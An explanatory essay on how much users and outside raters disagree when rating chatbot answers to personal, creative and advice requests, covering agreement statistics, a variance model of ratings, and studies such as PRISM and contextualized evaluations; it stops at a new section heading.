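# How much people differ over AI answers to personal, creative and advice requests

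## How disagreement between users and outside raters is measured

Developers of AI chatbots train and test their systems on preference ratings. A person, or another AI model, reads one or more answers to a request and records how good each one is, or which is best. Often the rater did not write the request, which may matter a good deal when somebody wants advice, creative writing or help with their own life. It matters little for a question like the capital of France, because anybody can check the answer. Personal, creative and advice requests are common. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together accounted for nearly 80%.

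Users and outside raters may disagree because people want different things from the same request, or because the rater lacks facts that the user knows. It is also possible that nearly everybody shares most preferences, and that any remaining disagreement is hard to distinguish from carelessness. Users may also be poor judges of the answers they get, particularly when they get the advice they hoped for.

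Several of these can be at work in a single case. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a short wedding toast for his brother, and it offers two drafts. One is warm, recalling childhood holidays and thanking both parents. The other is dry and mostly about the brother's lateness. A hired rater sees the request and both drafts and picks the warm one because it sounds like what people say at weddings. The man picks the dry one, partly because his father left when the boys were small and thanking both parents would silence the room. He also finds sentimental speeches hard to sit through and would want the dry draft at anybody's wedding. Either of them might also have chosen differently on another day for no reason.

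The man is the *asker*, the person who wrote the request and whom the answer is for. The hired rater is an *outsider*, a human or AI who judges an answer to someone else's request. The father's absence is an example of *missing context*, the goals, circumstances and background that the asker knows but did not state in the request. The dislike of sentiment is an example of *taste*, a lasting preference for certain styles or content that remains when goals and facts are the same. The arbitrary click is an example of *rating noise*, variation that does not recur when the same person judges the same answers again.

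### Who supplies the ratings

Paid strangers do much of the rating. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and collected three judgments per example. In the usual set-up, which they reproduced as a baseline, the rater sees only the request and two answers. One of their example requests is "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness looks fine to a rater who doesn't know that the asker has high blood pressure.

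AI models can also serve as outside raters, at lower cost. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training the company's chatbot, Claude, on invented requests for relationship advice. Claude wrote two responses to each request, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written principles. Because the requests were invented, there was no user who could disagree with the grader. Real users do rate Claude's answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but they choose when to do so, and a rating of one answer doesn't show how the user would have compared it with another.

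Some studies use participants who only partly resemble real users. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) started with 1,920 dialogues in which participants role-played an emotional situation with one of four chatbots, describing troubles from a script rather than their own, and then rated the conversation. The researchers hired other workers to read and rate the same dialogues.

The question put to outsiders also matters. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, distinguish first-person evaluation, by the person the answer should suit, from third-person evaluation, by someone working from a description of that person. They gave outsiders a profile of a real survey respondent and asked which of two answers that person had chosen. The majority of three outsiders was right in 190 of 300 cases. Predicting which answer someone would prefer is a different task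 from judging which answer is better, and an outsider may do badly at one but not the other.

### Personal, creative and advice-seeking requests

An advice-seeking request asks what to do or choose, such as "Should I take the job in another city?" Anthropic counted only conversations in which people ask what they specifically should do in their personal lives, which made up about 6% of its sample. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a broader category, decision support, which also includes business strategy and policy judgment.

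A creative request asks for new content. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of advice-seeking conversations, gives the example "Write a story about a dragon." Some schemes also count requests for emails and advertising copy. A request is personal if the right answer depends on the asker's life, whatever form the help takes, as in "Plan a week of dinners for me, I work nights and I'm diabetic."

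These kinds overlap, and the wedding toast is both creative and personal. Both 2026 classification schemes allow one main label per request, based on what the user is trying to get, so the toast would count as creative and its personal side would not appear in the statistics. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) allows several labels per request, and labels 58% of its roughly 26,000 open-ended requests as creative content generation. Figures for "creative" and "advice" requests therefore cover somewhat different sets of requests in different studies.

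### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters make the same choice. If a user and an outside rater judge ten pairs of drafts and choose the same draft in seven, agreement is 70%. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that percentage agreement can overstate reliability because some matches happen by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. Write Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected from two people who choose at random but keep their own overall proportions. Then

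κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for systematic disagreement. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs, each with a long draft and a short one. Each rater picks the long draft 80 times, and they agree on 76 pairs. By chance alone they would both pick long in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both pick short in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a total of 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. If each rater had split their choices evenly, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 76% would have given a kappa of 0.52. In the study by Dong and colleagues, 190 of 300 guesses were correct, or 63%, which with two evenly used options is a kappa of only about 0.27.

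When many people vote on the same pair of answers, researchers often report Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the votes spread. For options with vote shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 votes on each pair. With two options, a 25–0 vote has an entropy of 0, a 20–5 vote 0.72 and a 13–12 vote almost exactly 1. The maximum rises with the number of options, reaching 2.32 bits on a five-point scale, so entropies from different scales are not comparable. Entropy also ignores the order of the options, so an even split between 4 and 5 stars has the same entropy as an even split between 1 and 5. Nor does it distinguish a 13–12 vote between people with firm opposing preferences from one in which all 25 chose at random.

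Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If a user ranks four toasts A, B, C, D and an outside rater ranks them B, A, D, C, they order four of the six pairs alike and two differently, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other.

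Two raters' scores can be highly correlated without agreeing, as James points out. If an asker scores four toasts 7, 6, 5 and 4 and an outsider scores them 5, 4, 3 and 2, their tau is 1 even though they never give the same score. This doesn't affect the choice of which toast to deliver, but it matters when deciding whether any of them is good enough. The level at which a study computes the correlation matters just as much. In Svikhnushina and Pu's data, the correlation between participants' and outsiders' ratings was 0.32 across single dialogues and 0.97 after averaging by chatbot. Outsiders could tell which chatbot people liked, but not much about how any one conversation had gone.

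### A model of a single rating

None of these measures says why two people differ. For that it helps to write a rating as a sum of parts:

rating = shared quality + taste + context + noise.

Shared quality is whatever everyone would credit the answer with, given the request as written. Taste is one person's particular liking for this answer. Context is the shift that comes from facts only the asker knows, so it is zero for outsiders. Noise is fresh every time. Assume that the parts are independent, that taste, context and noise each average zero, and that taste and noise vary as much among askers as among outsiders. Assume also that all outsiders imagine the same default circumstances when the request gives none; the effect of those defaults then belongs to shared quality. Call the variances of taste, context and noise *t*, *c* and *n*. (A variance is the average squared distance from the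 mean, and when two independent quantities are added or subtracted their variances add.)

The expected squared difference between two ratings of the same answer depends on who gave them. When one person rates the answer twice, quality, taste and context are the same both times and cancel. Two separate draws of noise remain, so the expected squared difference is *n* + *n* = 2*n*. When two outsiders rate it, only quality cancels. Each has their own taste and noise, which gives 2*n* + 2*t*. When the asker and an outsider rate it, the context term also remains. It is added once because only one of them has it, so the total is 2*n* + 2*t* + *c*.

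The figures in the last column are invented, for ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Who rates the answer | Expected squared difference | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| One person, twice | 2*n* | 0.4 |
| Two outsiders | 2*n* + 2*t* | 1.0 |
| Asker and outsider | 2*n* + 2*t* + *c* | 1.5 |

The top row gives a noise variance of 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. Two outsiders' ratings differ by 0.6 more than one person's repeated ratings, and half of that is the taste variance, 0.3. The increase from 1.0 to 1.5 gives a context variance of 0.5. This increase is also the *asker–outsider gap*, the amount by which an outsider's rating differs from the asker's beyond the disagreement between two outsiders. Here it is a third of the raw difference. Telling the outsider all about the brother's family would lower the difference from 1.5 to 1.0, but no further.

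Adding more outside raters reduces disagreement only up to a point. Averaging over a very large panel removes the panel's noise and its members' separate tastes, but the asker's own taste (0.3), context (0.5) and noise (0.2) remain, for a total of 1.0 here. A *pooled model*, one trained on many people's preferences with no record of whose they are, can do no better than that panel.

Psychologists have divided the variance in ratings of beauty in much the same way. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. Among those told to follow their own taste, individual liking for particular paintings accounted for 46.5% of the variance, shared liking for 15.9% and error for 22.6%. For faces, shared liking was the largest part, at 44.7%. The second session was essential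 because a single rating from each woman could not have distinguished a real fondness for one painting from a slip of attention.

Correlations can also be used to separate shared judgment, personal taste and noise. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, raters' first and second judgments of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62, while different raters' judgments correlated at 0.37. Under the model, roughly 37% of the variation was shared, 25% was stable personal taste and 38% was noise. The 0.62 correlation is the raters' *self-consistency*, which limits how well they could be expected to agree with one another.

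Research on language data seldom measures how often raters contradict themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found that of more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive, 56 reported asking the same raters twice. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) cite this count in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. When they raised the idea with a researcher who runs rating projects, the researcher said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Abercrombie and colleagues argue for making such checks alongside the usual comparison between raters. In their own tests on four language tasks, people contradicted themselves about 25% of the time, according to Xu and Jurgens (2026) in *Beyond Consensus*. If that noise is independent from one judgment to the next, two people with identical views would also disagree on about a quarter of the items.

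### What the model leaves out

Malaviya and colleagues found that raters tended to agree more with one another once they all had the same background facts, which suggests that they had been guessing the missing context differently. Suppose outside raters' guesses have a variance of 0.1. The invented figures then fit a taste variance of 0.2 and a context variance of 0.6. Simple subtraction therefore counts some variance as taste when it came from guesses about context.

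Some people tend to give higher marks than others. In the model, this counts as taste, though it may only reflect how they use the scale. In the paintings study, overall differences between raters made up another 13.2% of the variance, and Leder and colleagues calculated their results with and without this share. Asking people to choose between two answers avoids the problem, since a generous rater still has to pick one.

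Noise may also differ between users and outside raters. Someone about to give a speech probably reads more carefully than someone paid by the task. Svikhnushina and Pu discarded about a quarter of their outside raters' assignments for signs of haste or contradictory answers. If users do rate more consistently, the subtraction understates the effect of context. When people rate the same answer twice, they may remember their first rating and repeat it, which understates noise and overstates differences in taste. If the wait between ratings is long enough, their tastes may change. Harvey and colleagues report no settled practice on how long to wait.

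The hardest limitation to address is that *c* includes anything peculiar to askers, such as pleasure at flattery or an inflated sense of having been helped. In the crossword experiment in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), users rated one AI assistant as clearly more helpful than the others, yet it significantly improved their accuracy on only one puzzle of five. A large gap between askers and outsiders therefore doesn't prove that the asker knows better. Agreement is also weak evidence that a rating is right, since raters can make the same mistake, as Harvey and colleagues note.

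Even if every assumption held, a study with only one of the three comparisons could not separate the causes. A squared difference of 1.5 between asker and outsider could come from a noise variance of 0.75 alone, a taste variance of 0.75 alone, or a context effect of 1.5 alone. The 25 votes per pair that Jiang and colleagues gathered all come from outsiders, so they provide no information about context and can't be used to separate taste from noise. Svikhnushina and Pu have two of the comparisons, asker with outsider and outsider with outsider, but nobody rated a dialogue twice. Their outsiders barely agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two raters, did not exceed 0.11 on any scale, so the outsiders' lack of context can't explain all of their low correlation with participants. The AI model GPT-4 rated the same dialogues with detailed instructions,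 and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the participants', against 0.32 for the human outsiders, so at least part of what the human outsiders missed was in the text of the dialogues.

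## The view that people want different answers to the same request

Two people can send a chatbot the same words and both be right to prefer different answers. On this view, askers and outsiders disagree mainly because of *preference heterogeneity*, stable differences in which answer people prefer to the same request. If so, better instructions for raters will not remove the disagreement. Supporting this view requires evidence that the differences last and that they are big enough for a single good answer to serve many people poorly.

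### Evidence from web search

The problem arose with search engines before chatbots, because a query of two or three words leaves out most of what the searcher wants. In *Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search* (2007), Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz had 15 people rate the top 50 results for about ten queries each, some taken from their own recent searches and others from a shared list. Participants marked each result as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to what they personally meant. Where several people rated the same results, their ratings matched 56% of the time.

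Some of the disagreement came from words with two meanings. For "cancer", one participant wanted treatments and another the star sign. But three people searching for "Microsoft" all said, in almost the same words, that they wanted information about the company, and they still agreed only 62% of the time. Of the 50 results, 31 seemed relevant to at least one of them, and at least two of them gave the same rating to only six of those 31. Teevan and colleagues suspected that the descriptions weren't detailed enough to capture what each person needed. If so, the disagreement was partly due to missing context, since one of the three may have wanted the share price and another a job.

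In *Potential for Personalization* (2009), the same three researchers calculated the loss caused by such differences, using ratings from 125 Microsoft employees. A highly relevant result earns 2 points, a relevant one 1 and an irrelevant one 0. Points count in full at the first position and are divided by log *i* at each later position *i*, so results further down the list count for less. Dividing each person's total by the highest total their ratings allow gives a score from 0 to 1.

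Two participants, A and B, rated search results for "slr digital camera". A rated four pages relevant, while B rated one highly relevant and two relevant. The best single list for both ranks the pages by the combined points from their ratings.

| Position | Page | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia, "DSLR" | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | About.com on professional SLRs | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Canon's product page | 1 | 0 |
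| 4 | About.com's gallery of SLRs | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Wikipedia, "Digital single-lens reflex camera" | 1 | 0 |

With logarithms to base 2, B's total is 2 + 1/1 + 0/1.58 + 1/2 = 3.5. Moving the gallery to third place, as B would prefer, would raise it to 2 + 1/1 + 1/1.58 = 3.63. The shared list therefore scores 3.5 / 3.63 = 0.96 for B, and Teevan and colleagues give 0.97 for A. A list made for either person alone could score 1.00. The researchers call the shortfall from 1.00 the potential for personalization, and it grows as more people share one list.

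For the five queries in the 2007 data that at least six people rated, the best single list for everyone scored 23% higher than the search engine's own ranking, and the best list for each person scored 38% higher. A better shared list could therefore have delivered about three-fifths of the possible gain, while the rest required knowing who was searching.

Even that remainder is probably too high. Each person's ideal list is built from the same ratings used to score it, so a careless rating counts as a real preference. Two people who wanted the same things would show a gap if each misjudged a few pages. Teevan and colleagues then built a system that reordered results using the files on a person's computer and the sites they had visited. It raised the average score from 0.57 for the ordinary web ranking to 0.59. Old files and browsing habits are a crude guide to what somebody wants today, so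 the small gain doesn't prove that the differences are small. The raters all worked for one company, so they probably differed less than the general public would.

### PRISM

A chatbot usually writes one answer, so it has a harder time pleasing everyone than a search engine, which can fit several people's favourites on one page. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links ratings of chatbot answers to the people who gave them. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. Most then talked with AI models, producing 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023.

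The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything at all, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something people around them disagreed on. Participants wrote their own opening messages. Up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers told the models to keep replies to about 50 words, so that length would not sway the ratings and to avoid tiring the participants.

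In the survey, people largely agreed that a chatbot should be factual, well written and helpful. Average importance ratings for these qualities ranged from 87 to 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. People agreed much less on whether it should reflect their own values or culture. Those ratings roughly followed a bell curve, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Creativity fell in between, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 22. But these are opinions about chatbots in general, and they correlated only weakly with the reasons the same people later gave for choosing particular answers.

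The ranking of the models depended on what people talked about and who was rating. Kirk and colleagues simulated a walk among the models, moving at each step to a randomly chosen challenger with a probability equal to its share of wins over the current model. They ranked the models by how much time the walk spent at each. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did very well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of these differences are due to chance. With random samples of 100 participants, the researchers could hardly tell the top ten models apart, and any one region supplies far fewer raters than the whole dataset.

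In the US sample, the most popular model won 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared, well above the 25% expected if people had picked at random among four replies. But in more than half of those rounds, people preferred one of the other models. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a single model to satisfy everyone.

This result doesn't show that people disagree about answers. It could also arise if everyone had identical tastes and one model happened to write the best reply to 45% of the messages while the others shared the rest. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment can't separate differences in preference from differences in what people chose to discuss. They also looked for features that raise or lower ratings in general. Refusals scored about 9 points lower, and replies with a numbered or bulleted list scored about 7 points higher. Together, the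 seven features explained about 6% of the variation in scores. The rest could reflect personal taste, noise, or some messages getting better replies than others.

#### The same message, rated by different people

An appendix to PRISM has a better test because it holds the request fixed. Under their strictest definition of similarity, Kirk and colleagues found 124 groups of exchanges in which participants happened to type nearly the same opening message and get nearly the same reply. Within a group, the highest and lowest ratings were 36.3 points apart on average. In 40 cases, two or more people rated identical replies to identical messages, and the average range was 35.4 points. Three people who asked "Does God exist?" and got the one-word reply "yes" rated it 71, 17 and 17. When the same person rated identical replies, the scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1.

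People differed from one another about six times as much as they differed from themselves when rating the same text twice, but that ratio is probably too high. Nearly all the repeated ratings came from a single screen on which two related models had produced the same text, so participants could see the repetition. They would probably have been less consistent if they had waited a week between ratings, as in the paintings study.

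Many of the identical exchanges were also greetings. Eight people rated the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. They probably used the slider differently, or judged the greeting against the other replies they could see, rather than wanting such different things from a greeting. Kirk and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish people who tend to give low scores from people whom the models serve badly. Rescaling each person's scores hardly changed the overall ranking of the models, but that ranking averages over everyone and so reveals little about individuals.

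#### Differences between askers

PRISM's participants rated replies to their own messages. Any comparison between two of them is therefore a comparison between two askers, and the dataset has no outsider ratings at all. In the model of a single rating from the previous section, each asker brings their own context as well as their own taste and noise. If their circumstances are independent, the expected squared difference between two askers is

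2*n* + 2*t* + 2*c*.

With the invented figures used there, this comes to 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.0, compared with 1.5 for an asker and an outsider. So PRISM could show large differences even if people had the same tastes, as long as their circumstances differed. The same is true of the people searching for "Microsoft". Under the model's assumptions, two askers also disagree at least as much as an asker and an outsider do, so PRISM's figures are an upper limit on how much outsiders' ratings differ from askers', and the true difference could be much smaller.

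Another objection is that Kirk and colleagues sought disagreement. Their instructions steered two-thirds of the conversations towards values or controversies, and popular topics included abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. This is a good reason not to assume that people differ as much over dinner plans as they did in PRISM. It is a weaker reason to dismiss PRISM as evidence about personal advice, because the values instruction also led people to ask about managing relationships and finding work. The unguided conversations, which included requests for recipes and travel tips, provide a less contentious baseline.

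The 50-word limit could increase or decrease how much readers disagree. A longer answer can include something for several kinds of reader, but also more for each of them to dislike.

### Similar answers can hide differences

PRISM may understate how much people differ, even though it covers controversial topics, because the models' answers were too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, someone who wanted a religious one still has to pick from them, and the data don't show that preference.

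Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out what people choose from a wider range of answers. Each respondent saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for a funny toast at the wedding of a groom the asker used to date. Each request came with an AI model's default answer and three others that the researchers selected to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in the middle. For most requests, the scale was one of two that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from a worldwide survey of values. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the second from concern with physical and economic security to concern with self-expression.

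Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's choices and found that the averages fell on every side of the middle in all five countries. The countries were much alike, so nationality would be a poor guide to which answers a person prefers. The researchers then had 21 AI models answer the same requests. In English, almost all the models' average scores fell towards the secular and self-expressive ends, a range that included only 41% of the people surveyed.

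The spread among people doesn't by itself show lasting differences between them, because random clicking would also produce a hump in the middle with people on every side of it. Each respondent saw about 14 requests on these two scales, or perhaps seven on each. If respondents picked at random among the three selected answers, scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their averages on each scale would cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.41 / √7, or about 0.15. To show lasting differences, the spread would have to be clearly wider than that, or the same people would have to lean the same way on one request after another.

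The respondents judged answers to other people's requests, and Zhang and colleagues note that people might apply different criteria to their own. The respondents' disagreements cannot come from private knowledge of the asker's life, as disagreements in PRISM can, though they may partly come from different guesses about the asker. The researchers also chose answers that were clearly distinct and equally plausible, so the survey is better evidence of how people divide when answers differ in values than of how often ordinary chatbot answers divide them.

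Ordinary answers seldom offer that choice. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from the same model, at least one leaned towards traditional values in only 15% of cases, and at least one towards security in 30%. When they asked a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling because one answer of a certain kind makes another of that kind less likely in the same set.

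They also tested whether the lack of variety affects training. For each opening message in PRISM, an AI judge picked the reply that better fitted a given set of values, and the researchers fine-tuned models on its picks. Models trained on PRISM's original replies expressed those values better than the same models before fine-tuning only about half the time, about what chance would give. Models trained on deliberately varied replies, all from one model, did so about 70 to 90% of the time.

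This is good evidence that ordinary preference data can miss real differences, at least in values. It also means that a disagreement rate depends heavily on which answers people have to choose from. Varied answers give people more to disagree about, but very similar ones can also lower agreement because people may choose between them almost at random.

Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the requests, whereas each message in PRISM had one rater. This is still thinner coverage than Jiang and colleagues' 25 votes per pair. The median rater took part in 26 conversations, against 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to check whether a person's choices follow a pattern. Raters gave written reasons for 44% of the comparisons. They wrote some of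 the requests themselves, but the requests that several raters judged came from the researchers, so Community Alignment doesn't show how an asker and an outsider would judge the same answer either.

### Do people prefer answers tailored to them?

If people differ in lasting ways, they should prefer answers fitted to them over generic ones. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to offer help unprompted, for instance with a reminder, using about 100,000 invented interactions with 1,000 simulated people. They then showed 34 real participants short illustrated scenes from daily life, each with a response from the personalised assistant and one from a non-personalised assistant. Each participant judged ten pairs, and the group preferred the personalised response in 62% of comparisons.

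The 62% may not support tailoring, because the responses were tailored to the simulated people and not to the participants, who knew nothing about those people. Participants who liked a response meant for somebody else may share that person's preferences, such as not wanting interruptions at a bad moment. Xuan and colleagues treat the 62% as descriptive. The participants' comments are more useful. People tended to care about the same things, including timing, control and level of detail, but they wanted different amounts of each.

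In a second part of the study, the same participants each had ten interactions with an assistant. Those whose assistant adjusted to their feedback gave higher average ratings for trust and satisfaction than those whose assistant stayed the same. But the 34 participants were split between three versions of the assistant, so the groups were too small to support firm conclusions.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a more direct test. Each of 28 volunteers saw 30 prompts and chose between two answers to each. The researchers used the first 15 choices to estimate what that person liked. For the other 15 prompts, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adjusted to suit the volunteer. Volunteers chose the adjusted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

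Here the answers did fit the people judging them, and 15 choices were enough to make a difference. Still, the adjustment may have improved the answers for everybody. A stricter test would have people choose between an answer tailored to them and one tailored to someone else. The follow-up experiment *PRISM-X* (2026) comes closer to this by having PRISM participants compare a model fine-tuned on their own ratings with one fine-tuned on everybody's.

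A large experiment on personal advice gives less support to tailoring. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked about relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a summary of a long survey about the participant's life and personality, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's started afresh each day. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation.

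If generic advice served most people badly, the personalised chatbots should have seemed clearly more useful. But Akbulut and colleagues planned the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller benefits. They also set each day's topic, and participants in the third group could explain their situation as they went along. The personalised chatbots mostly had facts about the participants and no record of which answers people had preferred, so the experiment is better evidence about missing context than about taste.

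## The view that outside raters lack facts the user knows

On this view, askers and outside raters disagree mostly because the raters don't know the asker's situation. People would largely agree on what suits a given person in a given situation. If the man with the wedding toast had told the hired rater about his father, the rater would probably have rejected the warm draft too, even if their tastes in speeches differed, because hardly anybody wants a toast that silences the room. In the model of a single rating, this means the context variance *c* is large and the taste variance *t* is small, so telling outsiders the facts should remove much of their disagreement with askers.

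An *underspecified request* leaves out information needed to tell which answer would serve the asker best. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity, where the wording has more than one meaning. "What is a transformer?" is ambiguous because the word can mean an electrical device or a type of AI model, and a careful reader can spot both meanings. "Is coffee good for you?" has only one meaning, but the wording gives no sign that the asker's blood pressure matters. The asker may not realise it either, because people rarely know which facts an answer depends on.

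### How common underspecified requests are

Malaviya and colleagues drew 3,580 requests from five collections that researchers use to test language models. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. GPT-4o labelled 76.17% of the requests open-ended, 27.46% closed-ended, 18.69% subjective, 18.27% incomplete and 1.87% ambiguous. A request could have more than one label.

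The share of open-ended requests is a poor measure of how often facts are missing. "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" allows many good answers, but most of them would suit most askers. The share of incomplete requests, which lack something essential, is a better measure, and it is less than a fifth of the total. The researchers then used a looser test, asking three AI models whether it would help to know more about the asker or what they wanted. All three answered yes for 1,881 requests, or 53%.

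In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) report a similar figure, with over half of 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant lacking critical information.

Estimates of the share of requests that are underspecified run from less than a fifth to over half, probably because the criteria differ. More information about the asker could help with almost any request, so a loose criterion will always give a high figure. Neither group of researchers reports asking users what they had left out of their requests. It seems safe to conclude that underspecified requests are common, but not that someone who knew the facts would rate half of all answers differently.

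### Giving raters the missing facts

Malaviya and colleagues tested what happens when raters have more facts. For each of the 1,881 requests, AI models wrote up to ten follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For a request for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland, starting from Basel, the questions covered the budget (economy, mid-range or luxury), the activities the traveller liked, and whether anyone else was coming. The researchers recruited 251 people to check a sample, and majorities judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question, giving every request an invented asker with consistent circumstances.

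Human raters compared answers from three pairs of AI models in three settings. In the standard setting, neither the models nor the raters saw the added context. In the second, only the raters saw it. In the third, the models saw it too and could tailor their answers to it. Three people judged each of 100 requests for every pair and setting, giving 2,700 ratings.

| Models compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and models |
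|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.67% | 75.00% | 76.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 65.99% | 71.33% | 74.67% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.33% | 74.00% | 74.33% |

The percentages measure agreement among the human raters. Agreement rose in every row, but only the increase from 65.99% to 74.67% was statistically significant. In that comparison, both the answers and the raters' information had changed. The middle column better isolates the effect of the raters' information because the models still answered the bare request, but its gains of about 3 to 5 points could all be due to chance. With only 100 requests in each cell, the study could also have missed real gains of that size. AI judges rated answers to all 1,881 requests, and their agreement rose significantly in every case, by 3 to 11 points.

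#### What the agreement figures mean

These percentages look higher than they are. For each request, the researchers took the most common verdict and counted the share of raters who gave it. A unanimous verdict scores 100%, a two-to-one split 67% and a three-way split 33%. Raters could choose either answer or call a tie, so three raters have 27 possible combinations of choices. Three of these are unanimous, 18 are two-to-one and six are three-way splits. If everyone chose at random, the average score would be

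(3 × 1 + 18 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3) / 27 = 0.63.

If raters never called ties, there would be eight combinations, two unanimous and six split two-to-one, and random choice would score 75%. The true chance level lies in between, depending on how often raters called ties. If they called a tie one time in ten and otherwise chose between the two answers at random, they would score 69%.

Raters who saw only the bare requests scored between 66% and 71% for agreement, which may be hardly more than people choosing at random would score. This supports the view that outsiders can't judge such answers well without more information, although very similar answers would also produce low agreement. The low starting point also makes the one significant gain, of 9 points, more impressive than it sounds, because agreement rose from 8% to 32% of the way between a floor of 63% and unanimity.

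But the raters who saw the context also had to check whether each answer met each of the listed conditions before giving an overall verdict, while the other raters had no checklist. A checklist directs everybody's attention to the same points, so it could raise agreement even if the asker didn't care about those points. When one answer met more of the conditions than the other, human raters agreed 77 to 83% of the time. Raters who simply counted the conditions met would also agree in those cases, but a real traveller might care about the budget and hardly at all about the activities.

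When raters had context, the share of their reasons that concerned surface features, such as tone, length and formatting, fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that raters fall back on style when they can't tell whether an answer meets the user's needs. That is plausible, but the checklist may also explain part of the drop, because people who have just checked nine conditions are likely to mention them.

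#### Changes in which model wins

Context sometimes changed which model ranked higher. Without it, human raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with the rest tied. When both the raters and the models had the context, the raters preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. The ranking of Gemma and Jamba also reversed.

Neither human ranking reversed when only the raters had the context. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed ahead of GPT-4o by 51% to 41%. The human rankings reversed only when the models also had the context and wrote new answers, so GPT-4o may just be better at following a list of detailed instructions. The AI judges' ranking did reverse for answers to the bare requests. Without the context, they favoured Gemini 1.5 Flash by 53% to 39%, and with it they favoured GPT-4o by 54% to 46%. They were instructed to prefer the answer that met more of the conditions, so they may have applied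 the conditions more strictly than people did.

#### Agreement among outsiders and agreement with the asker

Even a large gain in agreement would not test whether raters lack facts that would change their verdict. Suppose three raters compare two answers about coffee. They all assume the user is healthy and pick the answer that praises antioxidants. When they learn that the user has high blood pressure, they all switch to the answer that warns about caffeine. Agreement is 100% both times, even though the new fact changed which answer they prefer. Modest gains in agreement among human raters are therefore weak evidence either for or against the view.

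The added context was also synthetic. The person who originally asked about Switzerland may have had a particular budget in mind, but GPT-4o chose a budget without knowing theirs. Raters given the wrong facts could agree more with each other but less with the asker. A direct test would give the asker's real circumstances to some outside raters but not others, then compare both groups' ratings with the asker's own.

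### Safety ratings for vulnerable people

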